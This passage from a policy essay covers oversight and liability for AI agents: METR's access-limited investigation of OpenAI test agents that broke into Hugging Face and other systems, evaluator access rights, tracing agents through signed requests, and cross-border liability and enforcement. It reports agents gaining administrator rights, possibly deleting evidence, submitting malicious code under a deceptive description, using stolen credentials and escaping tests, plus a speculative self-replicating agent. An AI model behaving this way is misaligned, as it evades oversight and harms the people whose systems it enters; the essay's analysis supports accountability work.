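Even then, OpenAI's copy of the board may have been incomplete, because it was made on 20 July and agents had gained administrator rights over the host system by 19 July, so they could have deleted messages. METR thinks this unlikely. A more awkward problem is that the investigators did most of their reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but says it can't rule that out. An examiner could reduce this risk by checking a sample with another developer's model, preferably one that runs on computers inside the building so that no transcripts leave it.

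OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators' private report had more than a hundred. METR says that, except where noted, these restrictions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims.

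A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, imposed by law if companies would not grant it. The criticism is a little harsh, because OpenAI twice extended the investigation when it could have published after two days. But each extension was OpenAI's choice. A company with more to hide could have stopped at 285 transcripts, and the public would have had no way to tell how much was missing.

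### The redactions at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, took much longer. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Someone investigating misconduct would face the same difficulties over access.

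METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly states its main conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

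This is much better than deleting material without saying so, but readers still have to take the estimate largely on trust. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders can't read it to check.

The access did allow METR to check a public statement against a private one. In August Anthropic had written in a public document that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic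 risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without the private version, METR would have had much less reason to question the public one.

### Britain's access to American models

A government institute can lose its access as easily as a private evaluator. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it made available only to a set of American organisations.

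The administration reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. Developers may once more share models with the institute early. The arrangement is voluntary, as it was before, and either the White House or a developer could end it again.

A model that is good at hacking might find weaknesses in government networks, and it is reasonable to want to fix those before more people have the model. This American argument would justify a short delay with a fixed end, but not leaving an ally's testers out until after release, when other people are already using the model.

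### The EU's powers and Amodei's proposals

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, comes closest to having a legal right of access. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market.

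These powers would have given METR a much stronger position at OpenAI. The Office could have demanded the missing transcripts after the second visit without waiting for an invitation. But the Act's provisions on evaluating models do not expressly allow the Office to interview engineers or enter a laboratory, and the Act does not require it to publish its findings. For agents that a developer builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with Dots, the Office also has the powers of a market surveillance authority, including unannounced inspections. Its powers over a research prototype in California that nobody plans to sell in Europe are less clear.

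Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has moved towards compulsory inspection over the past six months. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. In September he said that every frontier company should give embedded evaluators permanent access to check its safety practices and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined legislation that would combine outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training.

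The EU's powers have the advantage of already existing, but Amodei's plan goes further in two ways. Evaluators would be on site all the time, whereas the AI Office steps in when it lacks information or suspects a risk. The government could also act during training, before there is a product to withdraw.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the comparison fails because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. The point about authority is right as things stand, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But that is a reason to give evaluators a legal mandate, and METR's review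 of Anthropic's August report suggests that they can be useful even without one.

### What a binding right would need

A statute could put the basic power in one sentence:

> The regulator, or an examiner it appoints, may inspect and copy any record, question any employee and test any model relevant to an AI agent's conduct, whether or not the developer has released the model.

The examiner should also be able to check that the records are complete. This requires access to at least two independent records of the same events, such as transcripts and network logs, and the right to choose the sample. The company should also supply the computing power, because few auditors could spend $400,000 in six days.

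The power to inspect records is of little use if the company has already deleted them. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short, because Anthropic did not find its January intrusion until August, and under a six-month rule it could lawfully have deleted the transcript before anyone looked. Two years would be a reasonable minimum for agents under test. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since a transcript of five million tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes up only about 20 megabytes.

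Logs from personal agents are harder to handle because they contain private messages. If a woman lets an agent search her email to book a trip to Kyoto, the deployer should not keep her inbox for two years in case the hotel complains. A better rule would require the deployer to keep a short record of the agent's outside actions for the full period, delete the rest after a few months, and freeze everything relevant as soon as someone reports an incident. The freeze should cover the model too. A developer could lock it away, as OpenAI did, but would have to let an examiner run it in isolation.

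An auditor's independence depends on who chooses it and who pays it. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. METR goes further and refuses payment, but it still depends on companies for access. Its comments about the drafting at OpenAI suggest that this dependence matters as much as money. The simplest solution is for frontier developers to pay a levy to the regulator, which would assign auditors from an approved list. A developer could object to an auditor that also worked for a competitor, but could not choose the replacement or end the contract.

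Researchers with no official appointment also need protection. To trace an agent, as an outside researcher did after the scans of the UN statistics site, they might have to probe it in ways its terms of use forbid, and could lose their accounts or face legal threats. The law should protect people who test agents in good faith, take no more data than they need and report a weakness privately before publishing it. It should not protect researchers who run an agent on a hotel's real website without the hotel's consent.

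The examiner should publish a result by a fixed date. METR published its findings on the July attack on 26 August, ten days after its last visit, so 60 days seems a reasonable limit for a first report. The company could ask for redactions, but the regulator would decide. Every report should follow METR's practice of stating what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

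### Secrets, security and too few auditors

Anthropic had a good reason for its redactions, since publishing the details of how a company speeds up its research could help less careful competitors do the same. But that only justifies keeping the evidence from the public, and METR's staff had already seen it. Trade secrets therefore justify a confidential annex, but not a refusal of access. The regulator and perhaps a second evaluator could read the annex, with penalties for anyone who leaks it. The company should also have to explain each redaction, because it could easily label evidence confidential when it is only embarrassing.

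Security is a better reason to limit some kinds of access. Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights, or a list of the weaknesses its agents exploited, becomes a target for thieves. Examiners can avoid most of this risk by working on the company's premises and leaving the sensitive data there. METR did most of its analysis on site at OpenAI, although the company sent the investigators their draft and some supporting material to work on elsewhere. The drawback of working on site is that questions can come up after the visit. The METR report notes several details that the investigators could not confirm because they had already left the building. A right of access should therefore allow investigators to return.

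The shortage of auditors will take longest to fix. The six companies in the White House accord must appoint external auditors by the end of December. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's policy proposals, notes that most of the institutions needed to assess developers have yet to be built. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

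Audits and investigations may need fewer people than one might expect. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Four assessments of that size every year at each of six developers would take about 660 person-weeks, or roughly 15 people working full time. Investigating misconduct could easily require several times as many people, because the logs are so long. Even 60 people would be a small agency by the standards of aviation or banking. Hiring them would be difficult, because many qualified people already work at the companies they would be inspecting, and a regulator would struggle to match their pay. The levy would help with pay, and if countries accepted one another's audits, the same specialists would not have to repeat the work for each government.

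Most deployers don't need specialists of this kind. If a hotel chain runs a booking agent on another company's model, an ordinary IT auditor can check that the logs exist, that the spending limit works and that the agent stops when told to. Legislators could require those checks now and reserve the scarce specialists for the few developers whose agents can break into other people's systems.

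## Tracing an agent and deciding who answers for it

An examiner's right to inspect logs is of little use until somebody knows whose logs to inspect. The hotel in Kyoto that receives 400 false reservations overnight has only its own records. For each request, its web server has stored the time, the internet address it came from and the name the visiting software supplied for itself. The booking forms also contain 400 guest names, which the agent may have made up.

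None of this identifies a company. The address probably belongs to a cloud provider that rents computers to thousands of customers, and any program can call itself an ordinary Chrome browser. Large organisations have the same problem. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI about the July attack when OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

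### From a web request to a responsible company

An agent is easier to trace if it sends an identifying code, like a car's number plate, with every request. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes proposals for identifiers that users and auditors could look up, and for ways to verify whom an agent is acting for. A code alone is easy to copy, so the deployer should also sign each request.

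To do this, the deployer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its website. Its software uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the request's details, including the time. The hotel's server checks the signature against the public key. The check fails if the sender lacked the secret key or if anyone changed the signed details on the way. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, published a general method for signing web requests.

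A valid signature shows that someone with the deployer's key sent the request, but the hotel still needs the name of a company it can write to. A registry could supply that name. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project modelled on the system that matches web addresses to computers. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, hopes it will let people trace a misbehaving agent to whoever launched it, but admits that the web's system does this imperfectly. A website's security certificate often proves only that someone controls the address, so a registry meant for legal claims would also have to check company names and record where to send court papers.

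The deployer can use the identifier and the time to find the matching entry in its activity log, and from that the user's instruction. The trail may stop where one company's agent passed part of the task to another company's agent. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, says that these exchanges usually go unlogged and are hard to reconstruct. The proposed remedy is to record at every handoff which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Engineers already have shared conventions for such records, and the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February. Srinivasan argues that a law is still needed to require companies to use these conventions.

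The hotel most urgently needs a contact who can stop the agent and can be reached at night, not an email address that nobody checks until Monday. If the 400 reservations arrived evenly over eight hours, the agent made 50 an hour. If a night clerk had noticed after one hour and reached someone who stopped the agent an hour later, the total would have been about 100.

### Where the trail breaks

Identifiers work best for companies with a reputation to protect. A criminal can leave the identifier out, or steal another company's key so the signature points to an innocent business. An agent could do the same without being told to. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI has said its agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. A signature should therefore count as evidence against the company it names,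 but the company should be able to rebut it with its own logs.

Agents under test are especially hard to trace, because developers don't assign identifiers to agents that are supposed to have no internet connection. Developers could partly fix this with little effort by registering the internet addresses that their test computers use. With such a register, UNCTAD could have looked up the addresses behind the scans of its statistics site instead of waiting for OpenAI to notify it. The method fails if the agents route their traffic through someone else's computer.

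Privacy limits how much an identifier should reveal. If an agent sent the same code everywhere, shops and advertisers could follow its user from site to site. The deployer could instead issue a different code for each website and keep the list that links the codes to the user's account. A website would then learn the deployer's name immediately, but could learn the user's name only through a court or regulator.

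Agents that run on openly released models are harder to trace. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run an agent on a home computer, remove the identifier and keep no logs. The developer can't see or stop this use. An investigator would have to work from the internet address to the hosting company and then to its customer, as in an ordinary hacking case. Websites could refuse unsigned traffic, which would give honest users of open models a reason to sign. But that would also give a lot of power to the companies that run registries and filter traffic, and a student with a home-made agent might be shut out of much of the web.

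Lopez describes a more speculative case in which an agent copies itself to a rented server and pays the bill from a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls. According to Lopez, nobody has documented such an agent, but existing technology would allow one. The server's owner could still switch it off after a complaint, but the hotel would have nobody to sue unless the law held the last person to run the agent responsible for losing control of it.

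### One flood, four countries

Suppose the hotel does trace the agent. Developer A, in California, trained the model. Deployer B, in Norway, sells the booking service. User C, in Portugal, told the agent to "hold anything good in Kyoto until I decide". The hotel, victim D, turned real guests away and lost $40,000.

All four contributed to the damage. A's model tends to repeat a step when a website is slow to respond, B set no limit on reservations, C gave a loose instruction, and D's slow website accepted bookings without a deposit. In most countries the agent itself can't be a defendant because only a legal person can be liable, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. Many courts, but not all, apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, here Japan, so D's lawyers would have to consider several countries' laws. D would also face the separate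 problem of collecting the money abroad.

To prove negligence, D must show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. The easiest claim is against B, since a limit of five reservations per customer would have cost almost nothing. A can reply that it did not expect a deployer to leave out such a limit. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), there are few precedents on how careful an AI company has to be, and the developer and the user both shape what a model does.

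Even a careful developer might miss the fault. If the model floods a website once in every 100,000 bookings, a test of 10,000 bookings has about a 90% chance of missing it. A court would have to decide whether reasonable care required testing ten or a hundred times as much.

Causation is just as hard to prove. If floods occurred once in 100,000 bookings before A updated the model and three times in 100,000 afterwards, the update would account for two of every three later floods, so there would be a 67% chance that it caused D's loss. That could satisfy an American civil court, which asks whether something is more likely than not. Japanese courts require a high degree of probability, so the same evidence might fail there. D would also need to know the two rates. A million trial bookings with each version would produce only about 10 floods before the update and 30 after it, and a small hotel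 can't run those trials.

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. But Srinivasan points out that the law doesn't settle which company is responsible when several companies' systems interact. D faces another obstacle in England and parts of the United States, where courts hearing negligence claims often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as an empty hotel room.

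**Product liability** usually spares the victim from proving carelessness, because the manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product. However, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* observes that the American rules were developed for physical goods, and agents are software. Japan's product liability statute covers only movable goods, so it would probably not help D either. The EU has recently extended its rules to software, but they would not help D because it is a business.

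**Computer-misuse law.** The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is a problem here because C wanted only one room, and A and B had never heard of the hotel. D's booking form was also open to the public, so the agent may not have gained unauthorised access to anything. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

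D's best claim is therefore against B in negligence, and even that might cost more than $40,000 to pursue across two legal systems. Holding A liable would be much harder. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published in Just Security in December, concluded that essential gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers". *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), published there five weeks earlier, argued that liability could restrain agents, but only if legislators changed the law.

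Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises his position as targeted refinement, with special difficulties only for complex systems and for systems that benefit third parties. His view fits B's missing limit, which a court could treat like any other careless design. It fits A less well, because A's model is the sort of complex system for which he sees special difficulties.

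Two proposed American bills would change what a victim has to prove. Under the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a victim could recover from a developer that had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack, so the parties would still argue about reasonable care. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. The Trump administration prefers existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", but the hotel's case suggests that existing law often doesn't make them liable.

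### The EU's rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without proof of fault if a defect injures someone, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The maker of a defective component, which could include the model's developer, can be liable too.

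The directive also eases the burden of proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the victim presents a plausible claim, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules would address many of the problems D faces with A.

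But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Google's Antigravity erased one man's whole drive. If he had bought a defective agent covered by the new rules, he could have claimed for the family photographs but not for the client work. ActuIA stresses that the rules don't cover lost money, and notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent.

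These rules also mostly exclude tests. A manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which would cover the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face could not have claimed anyway, because it is a company. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a paid product is still liable for it.

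A separate AI Liability Directive would have filled part of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, including claims by businesses, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026 about bringing it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants an act that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her reply is a weak answer for a victim, because the AI Act lets authorities fine a company but does not give the hotel a right to compensation.

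Courts may fill some gaps. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. If courts treated an agent's bookings the same way, the company running the agent could not blame the model, but a ruling about published words may not extend to actions.

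### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state can therefore focus on what OpenAI knew, did and promised, without having to prove what an agent intended.

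The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety. It says OpenAI's agents also gained access to foreign government databases containing health information, and that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. It accuses OpenAI of withholding details of those incidents from investigators. No court has ruled on these allegations.

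OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI may look less unusual because its competitors have the same problem, but California could also use this to argue that the danger was foreseeable.

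Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous. Boone mentions no payment to Hugging Face, so the suit is mainly a way of changing the company's conduct. Lopez takes the suit as evidence that liability works when an agent has an owner, because California knew whom to sue. It knew partly because OpenAI had said publicly on 21 July that the agents were its own. If OpenAI had not checked its logs, or had kept quiet, the state might not have known whom to sue, even though the agents had an owner.

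### Whether ordinary liability is enough

Tucker and colleagues think the Hugging Face attack was corporate misbehaviour and that the law already has the right remedy. In their view, the UN panel chose to treat agents as a new technical category and so set aside the more ordinary question of who built and deployed the system and what incentive they had to secure it. They argue that a company's liability for its own conduct is reason enough to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

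California takes much the same view in its complaint, dismissing talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and attributing the attack to OpenAI's decisions. This argument has two strengths. A judge can decide whether a company left a test network open without determining how training shaped the agents, and companies understand the threat of paying damages.

But liability mostly applies after the harm, and it depends on proof the victim may not have. The Philadelphia police could not have sued over the false tip they received until Anthropic told them where it came from. The UN panel, in a passage Tucker and colleagues quote, accepts that civil liability can make those responsible pay, but lists difficulties with causation, reasonable care and losses too large for a single firm. D faces the first two difficulties even after finding A and B.

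Porcaro proposes removing one of these difficulties by treating advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity. American courts already apply this doctrine to work such as blasting with explosives, where some risk remains however careful people are. Whoever carries out the activity pays for the damage it causes, even if they took reasonable care. This rule would suit a developer that runs hacking tests, because the developer chooses to create the danger and gets most of the benefit. The rule seems excessive for a booking agent. Victims would also still have to find the company and prove that its agent caused the loss.

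Tucker and colleagues are therefore right about whom the law should hold responsible, but ordinary liability is not enough without rules that apply before anything goes wrong. One can support such rules without accepting the panel's view of misalignment. A duty to sign requests and keep logs would make a lawsuit against a careless company easier to win.

### What a binding rule could settle in advance

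The rule could name a default responsible party, who compensates the victim and then recovers the money from anyone else at fault. For an agent in ordinary use, this should be the deployer, because it sets the agent's limits, holds the logs and has contracts with both the developer and the user. For an agent under test, it should be the developer. Srinivasan suggests that when several agents work together, the company that built the coordinating agent should similarly be presumed responsible.

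| What happened | Who compensates the victim first | Who may have to reimburse them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats bookings on a slow website | Deployer | Developer, if the model had a fault that it should have fixed or disclosed |
| A rival hotelier orders the flood | Deployer | The rival |
| A hidden instruction on a web page hijacks the agent | Deployer | Whoever planted the instruction |
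| An agent gets out of a developer's test | Developer | A testing partner that left a connection open |
| Someone runs an openly released model at home | That person | Usually nobody |
| Nobody can trace the agent | A compensation fund | Whoever later proves to be responsible |

Governments have used this approach for nuclear accidents. Two international conventions, from 1960 and 1963, make a plant's operator liable without proof of fault, even if a supplier made the faulty part. They also require the operator to carry insurance.

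A deployer would have to pay for crimes committed by its users, but a limit on that liability would make this tolerable. The deployer might pay up to $1 million per incident without proof of fault, and a victim with a larger loss would have to prove negligence to recover the rest. A court could also reduce the payment if the hotel's own website had made the flood worse.

Compulsory insurance would help ensure that there is money to pay claims. Deployers would carry cover for the default amount, and developers that test hacking agents would need much more. An insurer might charge less for an agent with a reservation limit and a working stop contact, which would reward precautions before any loss. Pricing will be difficult at first because there are few past claims, and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once if many agents run on the same model. Private insurers may refuse to cover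 the largest losses, in which case governments would have to decide whether to cover them or restrict the activity.

Regulation would need a fund to compensate people harmed by untraceable agents, much as British motor insurers jointly compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A levy of $1 a year on each of the 10 million accounts for Meta's personal agent would raise $10 million a year, enough for 250 claims the size of the hotel's. The fund would need to check claims carefully, since a hotel could invent bookings to make up for poor revenue.

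Finally, breaching the duties to keep logs and answer complaints promptly should have a consequence that helps the victim. If a company can't produce the relevant log, the court should presume that its agent did what the victim's own records indicate. A company that deleted its evidence would then be worse off than one that kept it. In the hotel's case, the server records and a valid signature would be enough to start a claim against B. B, which knows both A and C, would then have to work out who else should pay.

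## Making a standard bind across borders

A Japanese court can order a Norwegian company to pay a hotel in Kyoto for 400 false reservations, but it can't send an officer to Norway to collect the money. International law gives countries fairly wide freedom to apply their laws to harm on their own territory, but almost no freedom to enforce those laws in another country. To enforce a rule on AI agents across borders, a government therefore needs either the cooperation of the country where the company, logs or servers are, or the ability to withhold something the company wants in the government's own territory.

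### What existing law covers

In 1926 a French steamer sank a Turkish ship in the Aegean, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and a year later the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that it was entitled to, because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions at sea, but the principle that a country may punish acts committed elsewhere if they take effect on its territory still holds. Japan could therefore penalise a company whose agent breaks into a Japanese computer, even if the company's staff never leave California. The court also ruled that a country may not use its powers on another's territory without permission.

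That limit matters when a party tries to collect on a judgment. A Californian court will usually enforce a foreign judgment that awards compensation, if the foreign court had good grounds for jurisdiction over the defendant, but it won't normally enforce a foreign fine. The hotel is therefore more likely to collect than a Japanese regulator, though the company could contest jurisdiction by arguing that it had never done business in Japan and that its agent reached a Kyoto website by chance.

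A government can avoid much of this by making compliance a condition of sale. A company with customers in France has contracts and bank accounts there, and French authorities can act against both. But a small market gives a government less leverage. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer that disliked its terms could leave and lose little revenue. The condition also doesn't cover a company that sells nothing in the country but whose agents can still reach computers there.

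The EU AI Act is the most developed law of this kind. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. If a Texas company's agent screens job applicants for a hotel in Seville, the Act applies even though all the computing happens in Texas. Foreign providers of high-risk systems and of most general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators somebody to contact.

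The Act's preamble, however, refers to output *intended* for use in the Union. That wording fits a hired service but hardly fits an agent that breaks into a Spanish hospital during a test in Texas. The Act also excludes most pre-sale testing. For both reasons, its reach beyond the Union is least useful for the kind of accident that happened in 2026.

Governments also have a duty, which lawyers call due diligence, to take reasonable care that activity on their territory does not harm others abroad. In 1949, for example, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The court reasoned that Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

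Just Security says that international law "arguably" requires states to take such care over AI agents, including when an agent's malfunction harms a private company in another country. Governments disagree about whether the duty is binding online at all. Even if it is, an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state, and states are usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the American government could hardly have known earlier. A government would find it much harder to call a similar break-in unforeseeable today. But no text specifies what reasonable care involves, so a government could claim to have met the duty by asking companies to be careful.

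The UN's norms for states' conduct online, which governments endorsed in 2015, come closer to addressing the practical problem. One norm asks states not to knowingly allow internationally wrongful acts from their territory. Another asks them to help when a malicious act hits another country's critical infrastructure. Diplomats wrote these norms to deal with hostile governments and criminals. The norms may not cover an accident caused by a private company's AI agent, because only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act and an accident may not count as malicious. They are also voluntary, so a government that ignores a request for help breaks no law.

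Partnership on AI lists the remaining gaps as weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting domestic frameworks. Human rights treaties don't fill these gaps. States must protect people from some harm by private companies, but the companies' own human rights commitments are voluntary.

### Three arguments for a common standard

The simplest argument is that the harm crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that AI working outside human control was a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Readers can accept this argument without sharing Bengio's fears about future systems, because neither a hospital nor its government can inspect a test network in another country.

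No country sees every incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents reached a company in New York, a UN agency in Geneva and a German-language wiki. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that one of the agents had also accessed a government database of health statistics. Each victim could see only its own case. A regulator that received all four reports might have noticed that one developer's test environments kept failing. This supports sharing reports, but governments can do that without agreeing on penalties or audits.

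The claim that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest is more doubtful. Moving the head office achieves little if the law applies wherever the company sells its product. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance could move easily because it had little besides software and staff. It left China soon after its launch in 2017, moved on to Japan and Malta, and later claimed to have no headquarters. But it still served American customers because the market was so large, and in 2023, after the authorities had taken six years to prove their case, it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

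Tests are different because they have no customers, so a developer could rent computers in a permissive country, run its hacking tests there and still sell agents in Paris. Training a frontier model abroad would be much harder, since it takes enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. Governments can also restrict access to computing power abroad. In November the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict Chinese organisations' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in other countries' data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

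The leading American developers have so far had no reason to leave, because no federal statute requires them to contain their tests. The risk that developers will leave is therefore the weakest of the three arguments, though it is a reason to design rules carefully, particularly for testing. The cost of complying with many different laws may be a better argument, and it also appeals to companies. At the same Security Council meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments to "establish common standards" for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

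### Four ways to enforce one

Other industries have found ways to make countries follow common standards without a world police force.

| Model | What the checkers examine | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation audits | A government's laws, inspectors and licensing of airlines | A published finding; other countries may restrict the airlines |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and sites, against what the government has declared | A report to the UN Security Council |
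| Financial-crime listings | A government's laws against money laundering, and their results | A public listing; foreign banks apply extra checks |
| Ozone trade measures | Whether a country has joined the treaty or follows it anyway | A ban on trade with it in the controlled chemicals |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments, and the governments inspect the airlines. In 2015, ICAO flagged a serious concern about how Thailand licensed its airlines. ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

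An agency for AI agents could similarly check whether a government has a regulator with access to developers' logs, and whether that regulator has ever inspected a test network. If a country failed the check, other members could stop accepting its safety certificates and require agents from that country to pass those members' tests. This would suit a system in which national authorities do most of the work. The analogy with aviation fails at the border, because an airline needs permission to land and its aircraft carry registration marks, whereas an agent needs only an internet connection and may carry no identification.

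Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They look for discrepancies as small as about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. The closest equivalents to nuclear material in AI are chips and data centres, which are large and hard to hide. Inspectors could verify that a declared test cluster has no outside connection and seal its network ports. Member countries could refuse to sell chips to a country that kept inspectors out.

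But a model is much easier to hide than the computers that trained it. Removing plutonium from a store leaves less than the records show, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The nuclear treaty is also an awkward political precedent, because it does not require inspections of the five recognised nuclear powers on the terms it sets for everyone else, and those five hold vetoes in the Security Council. A similar deal for AI would exempt the United States and China, where most of the leading agents come from.

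**Financial crime.** The Financial Action Task Force, which is not based on a treaty, evaluates governments and publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls and a "black list" of the worst. Banks elsewhere then examine customers from those countries more closely or turn them away. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

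A list for AI agents could name countries that ignore incident reports or let hosting companies rent servers to anonymous customers. Cloud and payment companies in other countries would then check customers from those places more carefully. The list would be quick to set up, and private companies would do most of the enforcement. But banks cooperate because they fear losing access to dollars, and a hotel or hospital can't threaten a cloud company with anything comparable. Powerful countries can also receive more lenient treatment. The task force's evaluators found serious gaps in American rules on anonymous companies in 2016, but the United States has never been on the grey list.

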